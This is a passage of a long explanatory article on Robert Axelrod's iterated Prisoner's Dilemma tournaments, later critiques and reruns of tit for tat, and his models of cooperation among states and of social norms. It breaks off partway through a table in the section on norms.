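# Robert Axelrod's work on the evolution of cooperation and its use in AI research

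## The computer tournaments and the theory of reciprocity, 1979–1984

Robert Axelrod (born 1943) is an American political scientist, now emeritus at the University of Michigan, who studies how cooperation arises among people, organisations and states that each pursue their own interest. He took a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago in 1964 and a doctorate in political science at Yale in 1969. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) traces the change of field partly to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which broke out in his second year of college and made him want to help lower the risk of nuclear war. He was also interested in programs that play games. During a student summer job in a computing centre he had read about a checkers program that learned to beat its own author, and he later followed computer chess tournaments. In the late 1970s he combined the two interests,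 using a computer tournament to study when self-interested players will cooperate without an authority to make them. He concluded that they often can if they expect to meet again and each repays the other's conduct in kind, whereas Thomas Hobbes had argued in 1651 that they need a strong government.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can keep silent, which helps both, or confess and hope for a lighter sentence at the other's expense. Game theorists call keeping silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses the following payoffs, in points, for the player whose choice is on the left.

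| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 (T) rather than 3 (R). If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 (P) rather than 0 (S). Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S and R is greater than the average of T and S. That average is 2.5 here, so players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The two players' payoffs need not be equal or even in the same units, which is why Axelrod felt able to apply the game to senators, firms and bacteria.

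Playing the game repeatedly can change the problem, but does not always. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in *Games and Decisions* (1957), the textbook from which Axelrod learned the subject, that cooperation unravels if both players know how many moves there will be. Neither player has a reason to cooperate on the last move. Knowing that, neither has a reason to cooperate on the move before it, and so on back to the start. Axelrod found the logic impeccable but doubted that two real people with 200 moves ahead of them would follow it. The argument also does not apply when the players cannot tell which meeting will be their last.

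For that case he used a number, w, for the weight of each move relative to the one before it. It lies between 0 and 1 because people value later gains less and any relationship may end. Axelrod called the influence of later moves on the present choice the "shadow of the future". Earning one point on every move is worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), or 10 points when w is 0.9.

When w is high, no strategy is best against everybody. The best reply to someone who always defects is to do the same, but the best reply to someone who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards is never to defect. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the other strategies it meets. Axelrod could learn little about those from the existing experiments, since nearly all the subjects were new to the game. He tried having the social scientist James March, who knew the game, play against a program.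 After a few moves March was delighted to be ahead of the computer and had not noticed that both were doing badly. Axelrod decided that he needed carefully designed strategies on both sides.

### The first tournament

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) described a tournament for which he had invited game theorists to submit programs. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a fifteenth that cooperated or defected at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself in games of 200 moves. He ran the whole round robin five times to make the average scores more stable. Two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 in a game, and two that always defected would each score 200.

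Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the shortest program and won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, against 500 for the runner-up. The result was less surprising than it may seem, since most contestants had read that tit for tat did well in a preliminary tournament, and many had tried to improve on it.

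Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect (he overlooked defections in the last couple of moves). The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points whenever they played each other, and there were enough of them for these games to raise all their averages.

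Tit for tat won even though it can never outscore the player it faces. The gap between the two scores in a game changes only when one side defects alone, which gives that side 5 points and the other nothing. Tit for tat defects alone only when the other player has defected and then gone back to cooperating. Lone defections therefore alternate between the two sides, starting with the other player's, so tit for tat ends every game either level or exactly 5 points behind. It won because the tournament counted total points, not games won, and its partners usually ended up cooperating with it.

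The game between tit for tat and an entry by Johann Joss shows how occasional unprovoked defections could lower both players' scores. Joss's program played tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player cooperated. It did so on move 6. Tit for tat defected in response on move 7, Joss's program responded in kind on move 8, and the two kept taking turns defecting. Another unprovoked defection by Joss's program on move 25 started a second alternating series that overlapped with the first, so both programs defected on every remaining move. Joss's program won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

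Since the nice programs all scored about the same with each other, their order depended on the other seven entries, and mostly on two that Axelrod called "kingmakers" because they did poorly themselves but decided who came first. The more important one, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after it had cooperated and after it had defected. If the two estimates were close, its own behaviour seemed to make no difference, so it defected. Both estimates started at one half, so it always defected on the first two moves, and many opponents retaliated. Tit for tat and the runner-up happened to respond in a way that shifted its estimates towards cooperation. The other nice programs ended up in mutual defection with it.

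This makes tit for tat's four-point lead look rather fragile. Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten it in the same field. One was a version of Downing's program that started by assuming other players were responsive. Another, modelled on chess programs, had won the preliminary tournament. The third was "tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to all the contestants as a sample entry, and anyone who had submitted it would have won. He thought that even experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive, and that one tournament could not settle the matter.

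### The second tournament

Axelrod (1980) described the second round in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists and gave every contestant the full analysis of the first round. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. He again added a random player. This time nobody knew how long a game would last. Each move had an announced 0.00346 chance of being the last, so w was 0.99654 and the median game length was 200 moves.

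The rules let people submit any program, including someone else's. Only Rapoport sent in tit for tat, and it won again.

Nice entries again tended to do better. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, including all but one of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen, and the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Forgiveness, however, did not help as it had before. Tit for two tats, which John Maynard Smith entered because of Axelrod's report, came only 24th. Some contestants had read the same report and written programs to exploit forgiving players. One of these, Tester, defected on the first move. If the other player ever defected in return, Tester cooperated once and then played tit for tat. If the other player didn't retaliate, Tester defected every other move, which tit for two tats never punishes. A subtler program, Tranquilizer, cooperated for a dozen moves or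 more before trying a defection. Both programs lowered the scores of forgiving entries, but other entries retaliated too much for the strategy to be profitable, and they finished 46th and 27th.

From the two rounds Axelrod drew four traits that he credited for tit for tat's success. It is nice, and it is retaliatory, answering any defection on the very next move, which kept programs like Tester from exploiting it. It is forgiving, because it punishes a defection once and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It is also clear, so the other player can easily work out what it is doing and see that cooperating is the best reply. The evidence for these traits is uneven. Results from both rounds strongly support niceness, but the right amount of forgiveness changed from one round to the next, as Axelrod acknowledged. The case for clarity rests mainly on his argument that complicated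 programs came to look random to their partners, and short programs did no better on average than long ones.

He then checked whether tit for tat's second victory depended on the particular mix of entries. He built six hypothetical tournaments, each giving extra weight to different kinds of program, and tit for tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a long series of further rounds in which a program's share of the population grew in proportion to its score. Harrington, the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, did well for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As those programs died out, it lost its source of points, and by generation 1,000 it had vanished too. Tit for tat held the lead throughout. However, the simulation introduced no new strategies. In both tournaments, every program also saw every move correctly, so neither tested how tit for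 tat copes with mistakes.

### When reciprocity can start and last

Axelrod asked whether anyone would gain by switching strategies if everyone else played tit for tat. He took his test from Maynard Smith's work in evolutionary biology. A newcomer with a different strategy "invades" a population if it scores more against a native than the natives score against each other. A strategy is collectively stable if no single newcomer can invade it.

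The calculation for tit for tat is short because the strategy's next move depends only on the challenger's previous one. The challenger therefore faces only two situations, one in which tit for tat is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. The best policy can make the same move each time a situation recurs, so there are only three policies to compare.

| Policy against tit for tat | Total score | w = 0.9 | w = 0.3 |
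|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − w) | 30 | 4.3 |
| Always defect | T + wP/(1 − w) | 14 | 5.4 |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + wS)/(1 − w²) | 26.3 | 5.5 |

(For the last cell the book prints 6.2. The formula gives 5.5, and the ranking is the same either way.)

Against tit for tat, steady cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as well as alternation when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for tat is collectively stable if and only if w meets both conditions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so the next move must matter at least two thirds as much as the present one. Any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate can be collectively stable only if w is large enough. Axelrod illustrates this with a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy, whose best customers suddenly find defects in the goods and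 refuse to pay because they no longer expect to do business with the firm.

This result has two limits. It rules out newcomers who score more than the natives but not those who score the same, and a player who always cooperates will do exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as they do. More seriously, constant defection is also collectively stable at every value of w, because one cooperative newcomer in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with. The theorem therefore explains how cooperation could last once established, but not how it could begin.

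Axelrod answered that newcomers might arrive in clusters. When w is 0.9, two constant defectors each score 10 points against each other. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector gets nothing on the first move and 1 point on each later move, totalling 9, while two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. If a share p of a newcomer's games are with other newcomers, its average score is 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is greater than 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. With w at 0.5, the share must be above one fifth. With the second tournament's w, about one game in 580 is enough.

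The argument does require that pairing not be random. The newcomers must account for a negligible share of the defectors' interactions, yet meet each other fairly often. Axelrod suggested that something like this may have happened in the early US Congress, where small groups of members lodged in the same boarding houses. Clustering does not help defectors invade a population that plays a nice strategy, because players of a nice strategy already get R on every move with each other, the most that any strategy can get against its own kind. If a nice strategy can resist one invader, it can also resist a group of them, and Axelrod compared this one-way process to a ratchet.

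### The paper with Hamilton

Axelrod suspected that this work was relevant to biology and asked Richard Dawkins, who had written *The Selfish Gene*, to collaborate. Dawkins referred him to William D. Hamilton, who also worked at Michigan. In 1964 Hamilton had explained how natural selection can favour helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Hochberg, in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation*, pairs this with Robert Trivers's 1971 argument that unrelated animals can keep cooperating if they return each other's help over repeated meetings. Biologists lacked a formal account of how such cooperation starts and why cheats do not destroy it.

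Axelrod and Hamilton published "The Evolution of Cooperation" in *Science* in March 1981, and the later book reused its title. By Hamilton's account, Axelrod contributed the basic ideas and the tournaments, while Hamilton added the biological examples and a natural scientist's style. Axelrod considers this too modest, because Hamilton could test an idea on the spot against what he knew of species from bacteria to primates. The paper treated w as the probability that two individuals meet again, and it described two ways cooperation could start in a population of defectors. One was the clustering argument, and the other was that cooperation might begin among relatives, who have a genetic stake in each other's success, and then spread to strangers once animals made their help depend on getting help back.

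Reciprocity can evolve without a brain, as long as behaviour responds to what the partner does and offspring can inherit it. But the same partners have to keep meeting. In the version in Axelrod's book, small fish that clean parasites off larger ones fit this pattern, since they seem to live only on coasts and reefs, where animals keep to fixed territories, and not in the open sea. A fall in w should make cooperation less likely, and some normally harmless gut bacteria do turn dangerous when a wound puts their host's life at risk. One of the more adventurous suggestions explained certain birth defects by "defecting" chromosomes, and the text itself calls a central step in that explanation pure speculation. Axelrod later wrote that not all of Hamilton's proposed applications had held up.

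Axelrod's favourite among the later biological tests is Manfred Milinski's experiment on sticklebacks, small fish that often approach a pike in pairs to see how dangerous it is. Milinski gave a single fish a dummy pike and a mirror, so that its reflection seemed to be a companion. When he angled the mirror so that the reflection kept level, the fish usually went closer to the pike than when the reflection hung back. Reciprocity predicts this behaviour, but Axelrod calls the result a strong hint rather than a proof.

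### The trenches and the advice

Axelrod's 1984 book combined the tournaments, the theorems and the biology with a historical case. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers often avoided hurting the enemy as long as the enemy did the same. The sociologist Tony Ashworth had documented this "live and let live" system in 1980, using the diaries, letters and memoirs of men in nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod treated the facing battalions as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Weakening the enemy was useful whatever the enemy did, since a major battle might come, but both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual harm. They also faced the same opponents for weeks, unlike troops in a war of movement.

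Restraint began in small ways, for instance when both sides fetched their rations at the same hour or when bad weather made fighting impossible. Snipers shot neat holes in cottage walls to show that this restraint was not weakness. Soldiers often retaliated more harshly than tit for tat, firing two or three shots for each one they received. The generals tried to end the system but could not check whether men were aiming to miss. Trench raids ended it, because each raid produced either prisoners or casualties, which headquarters could check.

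After a salvo landed during one quiet spell, a German soldier climbed up to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod took this as a sign that cooperation had changed what the men wanted, a change his game cannot represent because it holds the payoffs fixed. The case is suggestive at best as support for the theory. Axelrod said he picked it out of a huge number of possible historical events and did not expect it to do much to convince people. Many readers nevertheless took it as compelling evidence that his work applied to the real world.

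Axelrod also turned his results into advice for anyone in a long-running Prisoner's Dilemma: do not be envious, do not be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and do not be too clever. The warning about envy came from his classroom. He told students to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, and to ignore the other player's total. They compared scores anyway, someone defected to get ahead, and both ended up with fewer points. For people who can change the rules, he recommended making meetings more frequent or more durable, altering the payoffs, and teaching people to value reciprocity. He recommended the reverse for regulators who want to stop firms from fixing prices. This advice depends on w, and Axelrod said that with someone you are unlikely to see again, defecting at once is better than being nice.

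### Reception

*The Evolution of Cooperation* found a wide audience partly through Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Axelrod had sent him the manuscript without knowing him. Hofstadter devoted his May 1983 column in *Scientific American* to the tournaments and introduced Axelrod to his own editor at Basic Books, Martin Kessler. Kessler warned that every equation halves the number of readers, and Axelrod put the proofs in an appendix. Richard Dawkins presented the ideas in a 1986 BBC documentary, "Nice Guys Finish First", and reused the title for a chapter he added to *The Selfish Gene* in 1989.

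The *Science* paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize. Axelrod received a MacArthur Fellowship in 1987 and the National Medal of Science for 2014. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a revised edition of the book from 2006, with a foreword by Dawkins, and another from 2025, with a new afterword.

Hofstadter admired the work but thought it left something out. At an event for Axelrod's seventieth birthday, he described a shop clerk who had run after him, a stranger, to return a forgotten $20 bill. The clerk could expect nothing back, and Hofstadter asked whether such kindness needs a different explanation. Axelrod replied that his programs are egoists by definition, and that he had been interested in how cooperation could emerge even among egoists. He agreed that people also act from altruism, sometimes towards strangers.

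## How tit for tat fared in later tests, 1985–2026

### Noise and its remedies

Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by accident on move 10. On move 11, B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap roles on move 12 and keep alternating after that. Each player earns 5 points on one move and 0 on the next, an average of 2.5 a move instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

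Game theorists call such errors noise. If they keep happening, the score falls further. Another error during the alternation can restore cooperation, but it can just as easily leave both players defecting until the next error. Per Molander showed in 1985 that, with repeated errors, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round in the long run, the same as two players who choose at random.

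Two tit for tat players who sometimes make errors average 2.25 points a move in the long run, and making errors rarer only delays the decline to that score. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates after the other has cooperated, and q the chance that it cooperates after the other has defected. If both players have the same p and q, the share s of moves on which each cooperates settles where s = ps + q(1 − s), so s = q/(1 − p + q). For tit for tat with an error rate e, p is 1 − e and q is e, so s is one half however small e is. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* proves that, in the long run, the two players' moves on any given turn are also independent of each other. The four possible outcomes are therefore equally common, and the average score is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

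Tit for tat's game against Joss's program in the first tournament had already produced this kind of alternation. In a 1988 review of the field in *Science*, Axelrod and Douglas Dion recognised that strategies that do well without noise may do badly with it. In a 2012 retrospective, Axelrod admitted that he should have seen the flaw earlier.

One remedy is to forgive some defections, a strategy game theorists call generous tit for tat. Suppose a player forgives a share g of defections. Someone who defects once against that player and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points on the first move (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points on the next with probability 1 − g. The defector comes out ahead on average if g is above one third, so a third is about the most that a player can safely forgive when the future matters nearly as much as the present. With that much forgiveness and errors on 1 per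 cent of moves, the formula above gives a cooperation rate of 97 per cent and an average score of 2.97. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population with random errors in 1992. The philosopher Patrick Grim notes that generous tit for tat, rather than tit for tat, finally triumphed in that simulation.

Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defects by mistake cooperates even after the other retaliates, which stops further retaliation. This works only if players know when they have made a mistake, so it does not help when one of them misreads a move. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its own last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. For each strategy, the table shows the moves of two players who both use it, after one of them, A, makes a mistake. A's move is listed first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

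| Both players use | Move 10 | Move 11 | Move 12 | Move 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes but is easy to exploit. Against a constant defector, it cooperates every other move and averages half a point per move. The defector averages 3, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

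Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the three remedies using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies spread. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

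### Strategies evolved by computer

Tit for tat's victories also depended on which programs people submitted. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), Axelrod looked for strategies that no contestant had thought of. He used a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on biological evolution.

Each strategy based its choice on the previous three moves. Every move has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, specifies a response to all of them. Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are 2⁷⁰ possible 70-letter strings, or about 10²¹, too many to try one by one.

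Axelrod scored the strings against eight programs from the second tournament. Results against these eight accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the tournament scores, so they could represent the whole field. Each run began with 20 random strings and lasted 50 generations. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring. Each offspring combined parts of two parent strings, and occasionally a letter changed at random.

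Axelrod did forty runs. In most of them the population came to resemble tit for tat, and overall the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95 per cent of the time. In eleven runs, however, the median strategy did substantially better than tit for tat. The strategies in these populations had lost their niceness. They defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the reply to identify their opponent. Unlike any entry in the tournament, they exploited one of the eight programs and still came to cooperate with most of the others, though they cooperated somewhat less with two of them.

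Axelrod did not conclude that these strategies were better than tit for tat in general, because they had adapted to eight opponents whose numbers never changed. If unsuccessful programs had become less common over time, as in his earlier simulation, the strategies would have wiped out the program they exploited and lost their advantage.

In ten further runs the strings played each other instead of the eight programs. Cooperation fell at first, because few players responded to what others did, and defecting is the best choice against an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations cooperation began to rise. Some strings had begun to return cooperation, and they did well with each other without letting defectors exploit them for long. These runs are better evidence for reciprocity than for tit for tat in particular, since the starting strings were random and not based on the tournament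 entries.

### Theoretical objections

Axelrod had proved that tit for tat is collectively stable when w is high enough. Biologists usually require evolutionary stability, a stricter condition under which selection also eliminates rare newcomers that at first score just as well as the natives. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in *Nature* in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomness, is evolutionarily stable in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma when w is high.

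Tit for tat can run into trouble when two new strategies, tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat, arrive at once. Tit for two tats ignores a single defection. Suspicious tit for tat defects on the first move and copies the other player from then on. The table gives each strategy's total score when w is 0.9.

| Score of | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
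|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Tit for tat falls into alternating defections with the suspicious player, while tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection and cooperates from the second move on. Tit for two tats therefore scores more than tit for tat as soon as any suspicious players are present. Suspicious players would die out among tit-for-tat players alone, but they thrive against tit for two tats. Cooperation need not collapse as a result, since tit for two tats is cooperative too, but the argument undermines the idea that evolution must settle on tit for tat and stay there.

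Ken Binmore, a British game theorist, complained more broadly that people had read too much into tit for tat's victories, and that theory had already explained how cooperation could be stable. Game theorists had long known the folk theorem, so called because it circulated before anyone published it. It holds that if w is high enough, almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than mutual defection would can be an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Steady cooperation qualifies, and so does a lopsided arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, earning averages of 1.5 and 4 points respectively. The threat of permanent defection can sustain either arrangement.

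The theorem, however, establishes only that repeated play can sustain cooperation and, as *Direct Reciprocity* points out, not how. It also doesn't predict which of the many equilibria players will reach. Axelrod's approach was meant for players who have to learn by trial and error. Axelrod (2000) argued that people are more likely to use rules of thumb, experiment and imitate those who seem to be doing well than to calculate the best response, and that a theory of cooperation should study such players as well as fully rational ones. This is a good reason to run tournaments and simulations, but a weaker defence of general advice drawn from them, because what players learn by trial and error depends on whom they meet.

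In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson added a surprise to the theory. They found strategies, which they called zero-determinant, that remember only the last move and yet force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate one might ensure that its own average exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the other player's does. If the other player averages 1.5, the extortioner averages 2.5. The victim can improve its own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score three times as fast. (Tit for tat is the case in which the factor is one, so the two averages come out equal.)

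Extortion works poorly once it becomes common. When two such extortioners meet, each one's gain above 1 point must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so each gets 1 point, the same as from mutual defection. *Direct Reciprocity* cites later work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues and by Vincent Knight and colleagues, which found that extortionate strategies tend not to survive when successful strategies spread through a population.

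### Rerunning the tournaments

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, asked whether tit for tat would have won Axelrod's first tournament under a different format. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.) They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, using Axelrod's published scores. They did this for all 756,756 possible groupings.

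Tit for tat won 11.0 per cent of these tournaments. The original runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30.0 per cent, and the program that had come sixth won 24.8 per cent. Tit for tat reached the final 42.1 per cent of the time, more often than any other program, but usually lost there.

The published scores suggest why. The length of each game was known in advance, and the two most successful programs defected on the last two moves, so each beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the winner led by one point, 1,796 to 1,795 on Axelrod's scores. The regrouping therefore rewards defecting at the end of a game, which the second tournament prevented by hiding the length of the games. It does confirm that tit for tat owed its first victory to the "kingmakers" among the low-scoring programs, since those programs rarely reached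 a final. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit for tat tied for last place.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by games won. Tit for tat came last, with no wins, and the ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was negative (−0.45). This objection is weaker, because a player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to count wins. The choice of payoffs matters more. The physicist Tobias Kretz ran a long series of simulated tournaments and found that different payoffs produced different winners, even though all the payoffs satisfied the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

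The second tournament is easier to repeat. Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, asked Axelrod for the original programs when he started the Axelrod-Python library in 2015. Axelrod no longer had those from the first tournament, but those from the second were online, written in the programming language Fortran. The library, a free collection of strategies and tools for running tournaments, now holds more than 240 strategies. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) connected the old programs to the library without rewriting them and ran the second tournament 25,000 times.

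Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, originally third, won 31 per cent. Many programs made some choices at random, so with different luck Axelrod might have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it also tries to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks whether the other player seems random or defects too much, and if so it starts defecting. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell furthest in the ranking, to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug in its surviving code, but could not tell whether the bug had affected the result in 1980.

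To see what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries, they then added every possible set of one, two, three or four strategies from the 209 in the library that had not taken part, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85 per cent of them with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. These results support tit for tat less strongly than they seem to, because most of the opponents were still the original ones. Many of the original contestants had written programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. On average the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves. Knight (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, therefore took tit for tat's resilience as a sign that the field suited it unusually well, and wrote that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake".

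Changing the conditions had a larger effect than adding a few entries. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated on 61 per cent of moves, compared with 70 per cent for tit for tat. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the contestants, because many would probably have allowed for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

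In another test, they added strategies from a 2012 tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin built around zero-determinant strategies. A generous zero-determinant strategy won, with Borufsen's program second, generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

The largest noiseless tournament combined the original entries with the whole library, making 272 strategies. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen by computer, including the winner, which chooses its moves from a table of past play. Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place, was the best of the original entries. The trained strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. They had an advantage similar to that of Axelrod's evolved strategies in 1987, because researchers had trained them against opponents from the same library.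 Their success is good evidence that tit for tat is not the best strategy for a varied field, but weaker evidence that they would do as well elsewhere.

In 2024, Nikoleta Glynatsi, Knight and Marc Harper studied 45,600 tournaments with many mixtures of strategies and levels of noise. A summary of this work, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), describes the winners as nice and reciprocal, but also clever, slightly envious and adaptable. Axelrod had advised players to be neither envious nor too clever. The trained strategies in the 272-strategy tournament fit the newer description better than they fit his advice. Niceness worked best when there was no noise or the games were long, while players needed to be more generous when there was noise.

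### Trying every small program

All these tournaments used strategies that somebody had written or trained. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) objected that it was unscientific to study only the programs people happened to submit to Axelrod, so he tried every possible program of a given size. His programs were finite state machines, which have a few internal states, make a fixed move in each one, and change state according to the other player's last move. Tit for tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

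When the 22 distinct machines with up to two states played one another, the winner over many moves was "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Tit for tat ranked far down. An earlier study, *Automata playing iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had also tested every strategy in two small families, and tit for tat won in neither.

Grim trigger benefits from a field in which many machines respond badly, or not at all, to the other player's moves. One two-state machine alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever the other player does. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat averages 2.5 points a move against it, while grim trigger soon defects on every move and averages 3. Few people would enter such a machine in a tournament, but in Wolfram's ranking it counts as much as any other. Axelrod's contestants, by contrast, were trying to score well,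 though many had tit for tat in mind when they wrote their programs.

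## Models of norms, groups and states, 1985–2022

All these tournaments matched players two at a time. Trade wars and arms races often involve more than two parties, and bystanders may join in or punish one side. From 1985 Axelrod developed theories and simulations of groups, and he later modelled cyber attacks and took part in talks about them.

### Cooperation among states

There is no world government to make states keep their promises. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, and those of the realist school expect it to make cooperation rare and fragile. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, accepted the realists' view of states as self-interested but thought it did not justify so much pessimism. He and Axelrod wrote "Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy" (1985) as the conclusion to a set of case studies on security and economic affairs. The paper distinguishes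 cooperation from harmony, in which states' interests coincide completely and there is nothing to settle. Cooperation arises only when interests partly conflict and each side adjusts its conduct to the other's wishes.

Axelrod and Keohane named three conditions that affect whether states cooperate: mutual interests, the shadow of the future and the number of players. Interests depend partly on what leaders believe. Before the First World War, many European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they saw little to gain from restraint. Future dealings matter more when governments plan far ahead, when the stakes are similar from one meeting to the next, and when each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. These requirements are easier to meet in trade than in war, since a country can answer a tariff next year but may be unable to answer a successful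 surprise attack.

Reciprocity is harder with more players because a player must identify the defector, direct retaliation at it and have enough reason to retaliate. Two countries in a tariff dispute can do all this easily. If one of fifty countries overfishes a shared sea, the others may not know which one it was, and fishing more in return would hurt them all.

International institutions can help with each of these problems even though they rarely enforce anything themselves. They define what counts as a violation, collect information about who is complying and bring the same governments together over many issues. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a promised tariff cut could withdraw concessions of similar value from the country responsible. This rule turned a problem with many players into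 disputes between pairs of countries.

The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco attacked this reasoning in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). In Axelrod's game, players care only about their own scores. Grieco argued that a state must also worry that its partner will gain more and later use the advantage against it. To represent this worry, he subtracted from the state's payoff k times the amount by which the partner's payoff exceeds the state's, where k is larger when the partner is more threatening.

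With Axelrod's payoffs and k = 1, T rises from 5 to 10 and S falls from 0 to −5, while R and P stay the same because both players earn equal amounts. Tit for tat is then collectively stable only if w is at least 7/8, compared with 2/3 before, so cooperation is harder but still possible. Unequal gains are a bigger obstacle. If mutual cooperation earns one state 3 points and its rival 6, and mutual defection earns each 1, the first state prefers mutual defection whenever k is above 2/3. Raising w does not change that unless the rival offers compensation.

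The objection is weaker when many states compete, because two states that cooperate gain relative to all the others. It applies best to two rivals that might fight each other, which is awkward for Axelrod because he had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind when he began this work.

### Norms and metanorms

Punishing a cheat benefits the whole group, but only the punisher bears the burden, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. Axelrod studied this problem in "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986) with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple individuals follow rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern. In his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. Norms are therefore a matter of degree, and they can grow or die out.

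Twenty agents take turns deciding whether to defect. Each has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, with values from 0 to 1. On each turn, the computer randomly sets the chance that any one of the other agents would see a defection. The agent knows this chance and defects if its boldness exceeds it. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

| Event | Effect on scores |
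|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
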